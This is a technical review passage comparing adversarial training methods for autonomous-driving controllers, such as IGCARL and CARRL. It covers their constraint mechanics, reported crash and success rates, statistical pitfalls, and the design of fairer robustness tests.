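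Attacking less often reduces both problems but gives the controller fewer attacks to learn from. With five interventions in a 30-step episode, only 17 per cent of the recorded steps contain an attack. With three, the share falls to 10 per cent, or about six steps in a randomly drawn training batch of 64. The controller may learn to drive well in normal traffic but remain almost defenceless under attack.

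### Limiting risk and inconsistency

In IGCARL, the controller maximises its return subject to two limits:

average of Q_adv(o, π(o)) ≤ 0.01

average of (π(o) − π(o + δ))² ≤ 0.01

Here o is the true observation and δ is the attacker's change to it. The attack changes the controller's acceleration from π(o) to π(o + δ).

The first formula, the collision-risk limit, uses the attacker's critic, Q_adv, which roughly estimates the discounted chance of a crash if the attacker aims for a given acceleration now. If the attacker aims for π(o), the acceleration the controller would choose anyway, it is in effect not interfering at this step, so Q_adv estimates the risk of a crash if the attacker resumes at the next step. When the estimated risk of accelerating into the junction is high, the limit discourages the controller from doing so, even when its observations are true.

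The second formula is the consistency limit, which keeps the controller's action under attack close to the one it would choose without an attack. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a controller trained without this limit brakes when its observations are accurate, but accelerates and crashes when they are altered. A controller trained with the limit still brakes under attack, at 6 m/s² instead of 5.

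Neither limit is enough alone. A controller that accelerates by the same amount whatever it observes is consistent, but it will hit a car in its way. The risk limit helps make the controller's normal choice safe, but it doesn't require the controller to make the same choice under attack.

The results for TD3, one of the conventionally trained controllers, also show that steady outputs are not enough to protect a controller from attack. Fan and colleagues measured how much each controller's output changed when its observations changed slightly, and TD3 appeared to be the steadiest of the controllers they compared with IGCARL. The learned attack still reduced TD3's success rate to 3.4 per cent at ε = 0.03.

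The risk limit of 0.01 does not cap the crash rate at 1 per cent. At ε = 0.03, the trained IGCARL controller still crashes in 25.5 per cent of attacked episodes. If those crashes happen 15 to 20 steps into the drive, an accurate critic would estimate the discounted risk at the start to be about 0.2, twenty times the limit.

The critic's estimate also includes more than risk, because Fan and colleagues train the attacker with SAC, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour. If accelerations are scaled to run from −1 to 1, an attacker that chooses evenly among them would receive about 0.07 per step from this bonus even if it caused no crashes. The limit can push the controller towards safer actions, but it doesn't guarantee a particular crash rate.

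### How the multipliers enforce the limits

It is hard to train a neural network while forbidding every policy that breaks a limit. Fan and colleagues therefore turn each limit into a penalty and let training adjust its size. The controller maximises

return − λ₁ × (risk − 0.01) − λ₂ × (inconsistency − 0.01)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the multipliers. Training updates each of them by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.00005 × (measured value − 0.01))

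A limit's multiplier grows while the controller exceeds that limit, which increases the penalty for exceeding it. The multiplier shrinks when the controller is below the limit, and it can fall to zero.

For example, suppose accelerating into the junction has an expected return of 14 and a risk of 0.20, while braking has an expected return of 12 and a risk of 0.01.

| λ₁ | Value of accelerating | Value of braking | Better choice |
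|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 | Accelerate |
| 5 | 14 − 5 × 0.19 = 13.05 | 12 | Accelerate |
| 12 | 14 − 12 × 0.19 = 11.72 | 12 | Brake |

The better choice changes when λ₁ reaches about 10.5. With the published step size, a risk of 0.20 adds only 0.0000095 to λ₁ per update. Fan and colleagues train for 3,000 episodes of at most 30 steps, so with one update per step λ₁ would gain at most 0.86. It would reach 10.5 only if it started high or if training made many updates per step. The consistency multiplier, λ₂, can grow faster because inconsistency can be much larger than risk. If accelerations run from −1 to 1, changing from full braking to full acceleration gives a squared difference of 4, and λ₂ could gain about 18 over the same training.

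Fan and colleagues illustrate the effect of each limit with example scenes but report no success rates for controllers trained without the limits, so it is unclear how much the risk limit contributes to IGCARL's results.

### IGCARL's results

The strongest robust method in the comparison is DARRL. He, Huang and Lv tested it on a motorway, a slip road and a junction (*Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, 2024). DARRL's attacker also tries to cause collisions, and its controller also trains under limits on how much an attack may change the controller's policy and expected safety cost. Fan and colleagues say the main weakness of DARRL's attacker is that it looks for the most damaging change at one step, while theirs plans across several. Since both attackers seek collisions, the comparison does not test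 a general-sum objective against a zero-sum one.

The table gives success rates with their spreads. SAC_Lag is a version of SAC that adds safety constraints but does not train against an attacker.

| Perturbation bound ε | SAC | SAC_Lag | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 98.5% ± 3.4 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% ± 0.5 | 98.5% ± 0.8 | 97.4% ± 2.5 | 96.0% ± 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 35.4% ± 19.8 | 16.8% ± 1.3 | 57.25% ± 23.3 | 74.5% ± 1.3 |
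| 0.05 | 6.5% ± 7.0 | 4.8% ± 3.7 | 68.17% ± 2.3 | 87.17% ± 1.8 |

Fan and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 27.9 per cent over earlier methods. That is the relative gain at ε = 0.05, where the success rate rises by 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.03, the relative gain is 30.1 per cent, or about 17 points. The claim does not hold at ε = 0.01, where IGCARL scores slightly below DARRL and also below ordinary SAC. Those differences are smaller than the spread in IGCARL's results, so hardening probably made little difference at that bound.

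The result at ε = 0.05 is more convincing because the gap between the methods is much larger than either method's spread. At ε = 0.03, DARRL's spread of 23 points is larger than the gap and suggests that its training is unstable. If the spread reflects separate training runs, one run could produce a fairly robust controller and the next a poor one. IGCARL's spread is only 1.3 points, which may matter as much as its higher average to a developer who has to release a single controller.

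IGCARL and DARRL both do better at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.03. This is surprising because a larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does, plus others, so the best possible attack on a given controller cannot become less effective. Fan and colleagues may have trained a separate controller for each bound, with training against larger changes producing a more robust one. Alternatively, the attacker at ε = 0.05 may have learned less well. If the same IGCARL controller faced both attacks, its success rate against the best attack at ε = 0.05 would be at most about 74.5 per cent, because the attacker could reuse the smaller changes.

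IGCARL achieved its success rate without making the car much slower. Without an attack, the car averages 12.57 m/s, about 4 per cent slower than with SAC. Every attacked episode ends in either success or a collision, so none ends in a stall. When Fan and colleagues replaced the attack with random noise, IGCARL's output changed by no more than 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. This fits their claim that the consistency limit reduces drift, but the difference is small.

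IGCARL still led DARRL at two other traffic densities when ε = 0.05, but by only about 10 per cent, so some of its advantage may depend on the traffic it was trained in.

### Choosing when to attack

CARRL's attacker, like the one in *Less is More*, decides at each step whether to attack and which acceleration to aim for. Wei and colleagues set an attack budget of five because they think real danger is concentrated in a few moments, and because constant interference would dominate what the controller learns.

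This two-part decision complicates the attacker's training. Suppose the attacker decides not to attack at step 8, but its network still outputs a target of full acceleration, which has no effect. At step 12 it attacks and causes a crash. Ordinary PPO would give the unused target some of the credit for the crash and make the network more likely to output that target in future. With a budget of five, at least 25 steps of a full-length episode would produce such meaningless updates. Wei and colleagues therefore train the two decisions separately, and train the choice of target acceleration only on steps where the attacker attacks.

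At ε = 0.05, the ordinary PPO controller crashed in 87 per cent of episodes under CARRL's attack, which was limited to five interventions, and in 99 per cent under Fan and colleagues' attack, which could act at every step. The comparison is rough because the two experiments describe the surrounding traffic differently, but five interventions are clearly enough to cause many crashes.

### Keeping attacked and normal experience apart

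CARRL's controller learns with SAC, which repeatedly trains on a store of past driving steps. Wei and colleagues keep attacked and normal steps in separate stores and draw 32 steps from each store for every batch of 64, so the controller trains regularly on both attacks and normal driving. If one in six recorded steps contains an attack, training uses each attacked step five times as often as each normal one.

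CARRL also has a consistency limit, but no collision-risk limit. It requires the average KL divergence between the controller's normal and attacked policies to stay below 0.1. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. If the controller draws its acceleration from a bell curve of fixed width, the limit allows an attack to shift the centre of the curve by about 0.45 standard deviations.

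A controller could therefore meet the limit by driving more erratically, because a wider curve may shift further. IGCARL compares the accelerations directly, so widening the curve does not loosen its limit in this way.

Wei and colleagues apply the limit only to attacked steps. The two policies are identical on normal steps, so including those steps would lower the average divergence without making the controller more robust. If half the batch were normal steps, a divergence of 0.2 on the attacked steps would average 0.1 over the whole batch and meet the limit. If five sixths of the batch were normal steps, a divergence of 0.6 would meet it.

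### CARRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and ran 500 test episodes per seed.

| Perturbation bound ε | PPO collisions | SAC_Lag collisions | DARRL collisions | CARRL collisions | CARRL mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.67% | 18.33% | 0% | 10.98 m/s |
| 0.03 | 82.17% | 31.83% | 51.83% | 3.67% | 10.85 m/s |
| 0.05 | 87.33% | 50.50% | 57.83% | 4.40% | 10.91 m/s |
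| 0.07 | 90.00% | 61.33% | 65.17% | 38.67% | 11.28 m/s |

CARRL had far fewer collisions than the other methods at the first two bounds. At ε = 0.07, its collision rate rose almost ninefold but was still the lowest in the table. Its success rates at the three bounds were 96.33, 95.60 and 61.33 per cent, and the remaining attacked episodes all ended in collisions rather than stalls. The spreads between seeds were below 0.6 points.

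CARRL's advertised reduction in collisions of at least 22.66 per cent is in percentage points, whereas IGCARL's 27.9 per cent is a relative reduction. CARRL's figure comes from a comparison with SAC_Lag at ε = 0.07, where the relative reduction is 37 per cent. At ε = 0.05, the reduction is 46 points, or 91 per cent relative. Comparing the two headline figures directly could therefore make IGCARL's improvement look larger than CARRL's.

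At ε = 0.07, CARRL's success rate equals SAC_Lag's collision rate, and its collision rate equals SAC_Lag's success rate, with the same spread of 0.29. This may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking against the original test records.

PPO, which trained without any attacks, never crashed in normal traffic but crashed in 87 per cent of episodes at ε = 0.05. A controller trained on too few attacked samples should show a milder form of this pattern. CARRL avoids it, and its separate stores are a likely reason, but Wei and colleagues did not test the method with a single store.

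DARRL crashed in 18.33 per cent of episodes without an attack, which may have more to do with the training runs or the traffic than with forgetting normal driving. Ordinary SAC, which never trained under attack, also crashed in 10.83 per cent of normal episodes in this experiment, and the difference between the two methods is smaller than either one's spread. In Fan and colleagues' tests, DARRL crashed in only 1.5 per cent of normal episodes.

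### Is the slower car safer because it is slower?

CARRL's car is about 15 per cent slower than PPO's in normal traffic, although neither crashes. This looks like a mild form of drift, since the controller keeps the caution it learned under attack even when nobody is attacking it. As calculated earlier, a slower crossing loses almost none of the shared reward's return as long as the car arrives in time, so training does little to restore the lost speed.

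Some of CARRL's improvement under attack may come from its lower speed alone. At the maximum braking of 7.6 m/s², a car needs 11.1 metres to stop from PPO's average of 12.97 m/s but only 7.9 metres from CARRL's 10.98 m/s. The slower car also travels less far during each step in which the attacker misleads it. One way to test this would be to limit the PPO controller to 11 m/s, train an attacker against it and measure how far its collision rate falls. If the rate fell only slightly, the case for CARRL's training method would be much stronger.

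IGCARL's car lost much less speed, but this does not show that IGCARL is the better method. Wei and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, and its results come from a different attack. Keeping speed through up to 30 interventions is a different task from keeping it through five.

### What happens under continuous attack

To find out whether the attack budget helps training, Wei and colleagues also trained a version of CARRL, called HFRRL, whose attacker could interfere at every step. They then tested the controllers without an attack, under the five-step attack, and under the continuous attack.

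CARRL did clearly better than HFRRL in normal traffic and under the five-step attack. Wei and colleagues attribute this to HFRRL's lack of normal experience, which left it without a stable basis for ordinary driving. HFRRL's poor result in normal traffic is the best evidence of forgetting in either paper, because the two methods use the same attacker reward and are trained in much the same way.

Even so, removing the budget both gives the controller less normal driving to train on and makes the attacker more powerful. Training HFRRL with continuous attacks in only half the episodes would help separate these effects. If its performance in normal driving recovered, the lack of normal driving in training would be the more likely cause.

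Wei and colleagues also describe HFRRL and DARRL as too aggressive in every test, but DARRL's speed does not obviously support this. Without an attack, DARRL averaged 12.73 m/s, slightly slower than PPO, which never crashed. A controller can still be aggressive at an ordinary average speed if it pulls out at the wrong moment, but checking this would require data on the gaps it accepted.

Under the continuous attack, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 per cent lower than HFRRL's, even though HFRRL had trained against that kind of attack. Wei and colleagues describe this as a substantial improvement with only a slight fall of 6.5 per cent in the success rate. But because CARRL both crashed less and succeeded less, it must have stalled more. If both figures are percentage points, its stall rate was about 33 percentage points higher than HFRRL's.

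CARRL therefore seems to have turned many crashes, and some successful crossings, into stalls. That is probably a good trade if the car stops before the junction, but a much worse one if it stops in the path of oncoming traffic. The reported rates do not distinguish between these two cases.

CARRL's advantage under the five-step attack carried over to other traffic densities. When Wei and colleagues lowered the arrival probability from 0.5 to 0.3, CARRL's success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. At an arrival probability of 0.7, CARRL's success rate was close to 100 per cent at ε = 0.03 and above 50 per cent at ε = 0.07.

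### Learning from attacks without driving under them

A controller can also learn to resist attacks without taking the actions they would cause. Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained three cooperating cars to cross junctions in the CARLA simulator. In their published training procedure, the cars always drive on true camera images. At each step, the method also calculates an altered image and penalises the controller if that image would have changed its policy much.

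All the driving experience is therefore normal, which should reduce the risk of forgetting. But the controller never practises recovering after an attack has made the car do something dangerous.

The attacker seeks collisions by a fixed rule. It alters the image to encourage full throttle and wrong steering at the current step, but does not learn which sequence of actions leads to a crash. The controller uses a network to estimate collision risk and multipliers to enforce limits on both the attack size and the risk.

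Wang and colleagues compared their full method with a version that learned to reduce risk but without the constraints designed to resist attacks. They also tested MAPPO, a standard method for training several cooperating controllers with PPO. The table gives the average of the three cars' published success rates at a T-junction.

| Method | No attack | All three cars under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 81% | 13% |
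| Risk reduction only | 97% | 52% |
| Full method | 98% | 84% |

Learning to avoid risk helped considerably even without training against attacks. The additional constraints raised the success rate under attack by another 32 points without reducing it in normal traffic. This supports combining risk and consistency limits, as IGCARL does, although the cars, attacker and simulator are different. The risk-only version lacks all the additional constraints, so how much the consistency penalty contributes by itself is still unclear.

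Each result covers only 50 episodes. Results were weaker in a harder scene, a four-way junction with seven other vehicles, where the full method's average success rate fell from 79 per cent in normal traffic to 52 per cent with all three cars under attack.

### Keeping the defence separate

Another option is to leave the ordinary controller unchanged and train a second one to correct the car when it is under attack. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* after finding that conventional adversarial training overfitted and depended on knowing the type of attack in advance.

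Wu and colleagues' attacker adds small disturbances to the steering while the car overtakes on a motorway. It receives a reward for a side collision and a penalty for any other crash. They define dangerous moments by the positions of the two vehicles and penalise the attacker for disturbing the steering at other times, rather than limiting the number of interventions. This requires the designer to know beforehand when an attack is likely to matter, whereas CARRL's attacker has to learn it.

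The ordinary controller in Wu and colleagues' system follows a planned path by correcting deviations from it. It drives precisely in normal conditions and resists small disturbances well, but it is vulnerable to large ones. A controller trained by reinforcement learning to drive directly from images had roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Wu and colleagues therefore added a learned correction to the path-following controller. They trained this correction against attacks, and it switches on only when a detector finds that the car is not moving as expected.

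The combined system reduced deviations from the planned path by up to 78 per cent under attack. Keeping the correction switched off in ordinary driving should prevent the kind of slowdown seen in CARRL. But the protection now depends on the detector. If the detector misses an attack, the ordinary controller runs without the correction, and a false alarm makes the correction interfere with normal driving.

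## Judging the results of a test or a training run

A controller may crash less after hardening for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's objective. It may have trained for longer or under tighter limits on its behaviour, or it may drive more slowly. To show that the objective caused the improvement, an experimenter has to change only the objective.

### What the existing tests leave open

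The IGCARL and CARRL results do not show whether training against a collision-only attacker makes a controller safer than training against a zero-sum one. Both methods combine a collision-only attacker with new limits on the controller, and CARRL also keeps separate stores of experience. Neither team trains a version with a zero-sum attacker and the rest of the method unchanged. If such a version crashed just as rarely, the low crash rate would be due to the limits and, in CARRL, the separate stores.

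Their main tests also favour their own methods, because each test attacker has the same reward and alters observations in the same way as the attacker the new controller trained against. DARRL trained against a different attacker, and the ordinary controllers trained against none. Fan and colleagues also test random noise and small changes chosen from the controller's gradient, but they report how far the controller's actions shift, not how often the car crashes. Wei and colleagues' continuous attack removes the attack budget but keeps the collision reward.

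Testing against one attacker can also make two training methods hard to compare. Sharif and Marijan retrained two cars against each of their attackers. The cars' vehicle-collision rates fell from 0.55 and 0.40 to 0.08 and 0.07 with the attacker rewarded for leaving the road, but rose from 0.19 and 0.10 to 0.26 and 0.39 with the attacker rewarded for collisions. Sharif and Marijan conclude that collision-focused attackers are impractical for retraining. But they seem to have tested each retrained pair of cars only against the attacker used to retrain it, so the final rates come from two different tests. The rise from 0.10 to 0.39 is stronger evidence for their conclusion, though it comes from only 50 test episodes at one junction.

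*Off the Rails* (2026) looks at the objective more directly by measuring how closely an attack's changes to a fixed controller's input align with the direction of a collision.

### The closest published comparison

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison, and its results favour the zero-sum objective. In its method, ADV-0, the attacker drives another vehicle in recorded traffic scenes. A model proposes several paths for this vehicle, and ADV-0 estimates the controller's return for each by checking the path against the controller's recent drives. It then favours the paths with the lowest estimates and trains the model to propose more like them, while keeping its proposals close to recorded traffic.

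One of its experiments changes only the score that ranks the attacker's paths.

| Score used to rank the paths | Controller's crash rate | Controller's return |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 27.0% | 42.8 |
| Progress and collisions | 25.4% | 45.0 |
| Estimate of the controller's full return | 24.0% | 46.1 |
| Actual return, from full simulation | 23.7% | 46.3 |

Controllers that trained against the collision-only attacker crashed 3 percentage points more often. The paper gives no spread for these figures. In its main results, the full method's crash rate varies by 2.4 points between training runs, so a 3-point gap would mean little if it came from one run with each attacker. It would probably not be chance if it came from all 30 runs in the main results (six algorithms with five seeds each).

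The result is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on the left turn. ADV-0's controller loses a lot of reward for collisions and for leaving the road, so an attacker that minimises the controller's return still has a strong incentive to cause crashes. Against a learned controller, the ADV-0 attacker caused crashes in 40.7 per cent of tests, compared with 36.8 per cent for the collision-seeking CAT. It also made some cars stall at junctions, as expected of a zero-sum attacker, but the paper gives only examples of these stalls and does not count them.

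The collision-only score may also have done badly because it presumably gives the same score to every path that misses all the controller's stored drives, whether by ten centimetres or fifty metres. A graded score for near misses might have closed some of the gap without bringing back the controller's other reward terms.

The same paper also tests every controller against several attackers. The table gives crash rates averaged over six learning algorithms.

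| Controller trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule-based attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| ADV-0, path model fixed | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Rule-based attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

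The ADV-0 controllers lead the CAT controllers by 4.2 to 4.4 points under all four attackers, including SAGE, which none of these controllers trained against. If the ADV-0 controllers had only learned to resist their own attacker, this lead would shrink when CAT was the attacker. About half of the average lead remains when ADV-0's path model is fixed, so the rest comes from the attacker continuing to learn, not from its objective alone.

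This is good evidence that a collision-only objective is not always better for hardening, but it applies less to attacks on observations, where the attacker does not have to stay close to ordinary traffic.

### The missing experiment

The left-turn simulation would suit a direct comparison. Its controllers would all use the same algorithm and the same reward, v/15 − c, and would differ only in the attacker they trained against:

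- a zero-sum attacker, with the reward c − v/15
- an attacker with a raised collision penalty, with the reward 20c − v/15
- a collision-only attacker, with the reward c.

A fourth group would train without an attacker. All the attackers would have the same ε, attack budget and number of training steps. Mei and colleagues' comparison of solvable and unfiltered attacks is a good example to follow, because both groups of controllers used the same random sampling and differed only in the attacks.

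Raising the controller's penalty to match the second attacker's would change two things at once. It is better to do that in a second experiment, with a penalty of 20 for every controller.

After training, the experimenter freezes each controller and trains a new attacker of each kind against it. Reusing the old attackers would be unfair, because an attacker that has learned one controller's weaknesses may miss another's. The last test should use an attacker that was not used in training and that preferably attacks in a different way, such as by driving a nearby car. A table of the results would give the success, collision and stall rates and the mean speed for each pairing of controller and attacker.

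| Controller trained against | No attack | Zero-sum | Raised penalty | Collision-only | Unused attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | | | | | |
| Zero-sum | | | | | |
| Raised penalty | | | | | |
| Collision-only | | | | | |

With five training runs per row, this takes 20 controllers and at least 60 new attackers. Several patterns would be informative.

| Pattern in the results | Conclusion it would support |
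|---|---|
| In the top row, the zero-sum attacker mostly causes stalls and the collision-only attacker mostly causes crashes | The objective determines which failures a test finds |
| Controllers trained against the collision-only attacker crash least under every attack | The collision-only objective improves hardening |
| They crash least only under the collision-only attack | They have learned to resist one kind of attacker |
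| The raised-penalty row matches the collision-only row | Giving collisions more weight is enough |
| All three hardened rows are alike | Other parts of IGCARL and CARRL explain their results |
| The collision-only row has the fewest crashes and the most stalls | The controller avoids crashes partly by getting stuck |

Attackers trained for the same number of steps may not be equally skilled. Collision rewards are rarer than speed rewards, so an attacker rewarded only for collisions may need longer to learn. If its collision rate is still rising when training stops, training should continue until the rate levels off before the attackers are compared.

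### Counting every outcome

Ranking controllers by collision rate alone can be misleading. At ε = 0.03, TD3 had the third-lowest collision rate of the seven controllers that Fan and colleagues tested, but it also had the lowest success rate because about half of its episodes ended in a stall.

TD3 also crashed about half as often without any attack, so up to half of its crashes under attack might have happened anyway.

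Average reward is even less informative. Over 100 runs, Srinivasan and colleagues judge their hardened controller by its average reward and by how many steps it lasted. Both measures improved, but a car can last longer either by avoiding collisions or by driving so slowly that it meets less traffic.

If the attacker chooses when to intervene, the number of interventions is worth reporting along with the success, collision and stall rates. *STA* (2026), which tests frozen controllers in CARLA, reports the average number of attacks alongside the collision rate.

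### What a few hundred episodes can show

Suppose a controller drives 200 test episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1.5 per cent. The test therefore rules out only rates above roughly 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For n episodes without a collision, the limit is close to 3/n.

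| Episodes without a collision | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to the attacker and traffic used in the test. The episodes must also be independent. If they all start from the same 20 traffic situations, they provide less information than if they started from 200 different ones.

Comparing the crash rates of two controllers can take hundreds of episodes. If one crashes in 10 per cent of episodes and the other in 15 per cent, a tester needs about 700 episodes with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 200 episodes each, chance can shift the measured gap by 6 or 7 percentage points.

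### Differences between training runs

More test episodes give a better estimate of how one trained controller performs, but they don't show what the training method would produce next time. Each training run starts with random network weights and presents traffic in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. A different seed can produce a very different controller.

For example, Fan and colleagues report that DARRL without an attack has a collision rate of 1.50 per cent, with a spread of 3.35 points. Five runs would give these figures if four had no collisions and the fifth had 15 in 200 episodes, a rate of 7.5 per cent. The average would then describe none of the five controllers, because four would seem safe in normal traffic and one clearly would not. This is only a reconstruction, since Fan and colleagues do not state how many runs they used. Listing the result of every run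 would have shown whether it is correct.

A very small spread can also indicate a problem. At ε = 0.07, CARRL's success rate is 61.33 per cent with a spread of 0.29 points. Even if all its trained controllers were identical, chance alone would make their success rates vary by about 2.2 points when each was tested on 500 independent episodes. Wei and colleagues take the small spread as evidence that the improvement is systematic, but it may instead mean that every run faced the same test traffic, or that the spread does not come from separately trained controllers.

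The number of episodes is also uncertain. Wei and colleagues state that they ran 500 episodes for each of five seeds, or 2,500 in total. But they report a success rate of 17.83 per cent for PPO at ε = 0.03, which is impossible with 2,500 episodes, because 445 successes would be 17.80 per cent and 446 would be 17.84. The rate and its spread of 0.29 do fit three runs of 200 episodes with 35, 36 and 36 successes. CARRL's record of no collisions in normal traffic would limit its average collision rate there to about 0.12 per cent if it came from 2,500 episodes, but only to 0.5 per cent if it came from 600.

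This doesn't overturn CARRL's lead of tens of points at ε = 0.03 and 0.05, but it makes the claim of unusually stable training hard to accept without the individual results.

### From crashes under attack to a crash rate on the road

An attacker creates dangerous situations much more often than ordinary traffic does, so a collision rate of 25 per cent under attack does not mean that the car would crash on a quarter of its journeys. But a tester who knows how often each situation occurs in ordinary traffic can re-weight the results to estimate the crash rate there.

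Suppose that in ordinary traffic the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The controller then crashes 20 per cent of the time, and it never crashes otherwise. Its natural crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 crash in 50,000 encounters. An attacker that brakes hard in half of all encounters causes about 100 crashes in 1,000 tests. Each of those crashes gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability under the attacker:

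0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated natural rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, again 1 in 50,000. At that rate, ordinary simulated traffic would need about five million encounters to produce 100 crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) apply this principle to driving by training the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous encounters.

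When the attacker acts at many steps, the weight of an episode is the product of these ratios over all its steps. If cᵢ is 1 when episode i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its weight, the estimate from n episodes is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

This weighting works only if the attacker sometimes tries every natural behaviour that could lead to a crash. An attacker that always brakes will never reveal crashes caused by cars cutting in, so weighting cannot account for them. If the attacker tries a behaviour too rarely, a single crash can greatly change the estimate. For example, if a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 but the attacker tries it once in 10,000 encounters, one crash after a cut-in gets a weight of 10. In a test of 1,000 encounters, that crash would raise the estimated crash rate by one percentage point. Testers can reduce both problems by letting the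 attacker follow ordinary traffic behaviour in a fixed share of encounters.

The natural probabilities also have to be right. If drivers brake hard twice as often as the traffic model assumes, the true crash rate in this example is twice the estimate.

Collision rates under attacks on observations are harder to convert into real-world crash rates. Ordinary sensor faults occur with some frequency in normal driving, but a change computed from the controller's own network to cause a crash practically never arises by accident. IGCARL's 25.5 per cent collision rate at ε = 0.03 measures resistance to an attack and cannot be converted into a rate per journey.

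*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* links attacked and real driving in another way, with a lower bound on the controller's return in real traffic. The bound is the return under attack minus

√2 × γ × V_max / (1 − γ) × √D

where V_max is the largest possible return and D measures how far the attacker's behaviour departs from that of the traffic model. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, V_max is 100. Even a small departure of D = 0.01 then subtracts about 1,400 points from a return that cannot exceed 100. The bound may explain why keeping the attacker close to real traffic helps, but it can't certify that a controller is safe.

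### Signs of a bad test

An attacker has no reason to look for a second kind of crash once it can reliably cause the first. A test with 100 collisions may therefore have found only one fault. To check, the tester can sort the crashes by type, such as rear-end, side or head-on, and by what each car was doing beforehand. If pᵢ is the share of crashes of type i, a simple measure of variety is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

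A tester can score the variety of crashes by squaring each type's share of the total, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. Four equally common types score 4. If 97 of 100 crashes are of one type and three other types have one crash each, the score is 1.06. When one type dominates like this, the tester can repair the fault behind it, or stop rewarding the attacker for it, and run the search again. ADV-0's evaluation includes a related measure, the share of attack situations that belonged to rare groups, which rose from 14 to 25 per cent when the attacker kept learning.

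Some crashes come from faults in the simulator, which an attacker will learn to exploit if doing so brings it reward. For example, a simulator may place a new vehicle on top of the tested car. If it checks for contact only once a second, a car at 13 m/s moves 13 metres between checks and may pass straight through another vehicle. Crashes in the first few steps, overlapping vehicles and impossible accelerations suggest such faults. Rerunning the episode with much shorter time steps is a good check, because a real collision should still occur.

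The controller may also have had no part in causing the crash. Another car may have hit it while it was stationary, or the attacker may have made the collision unavoidable, which a solvability check can detect. Watching a random sample of the recorded crashes is slow, but it can reveal problems that automatic checks miss. If 15 of 50 sampled crashes are simulator faults or collisions that the controller could not have prevented, only about 28 percentage points of a reported 40 per cent collision rate come from crashes that the developer can use to learn about the controller.
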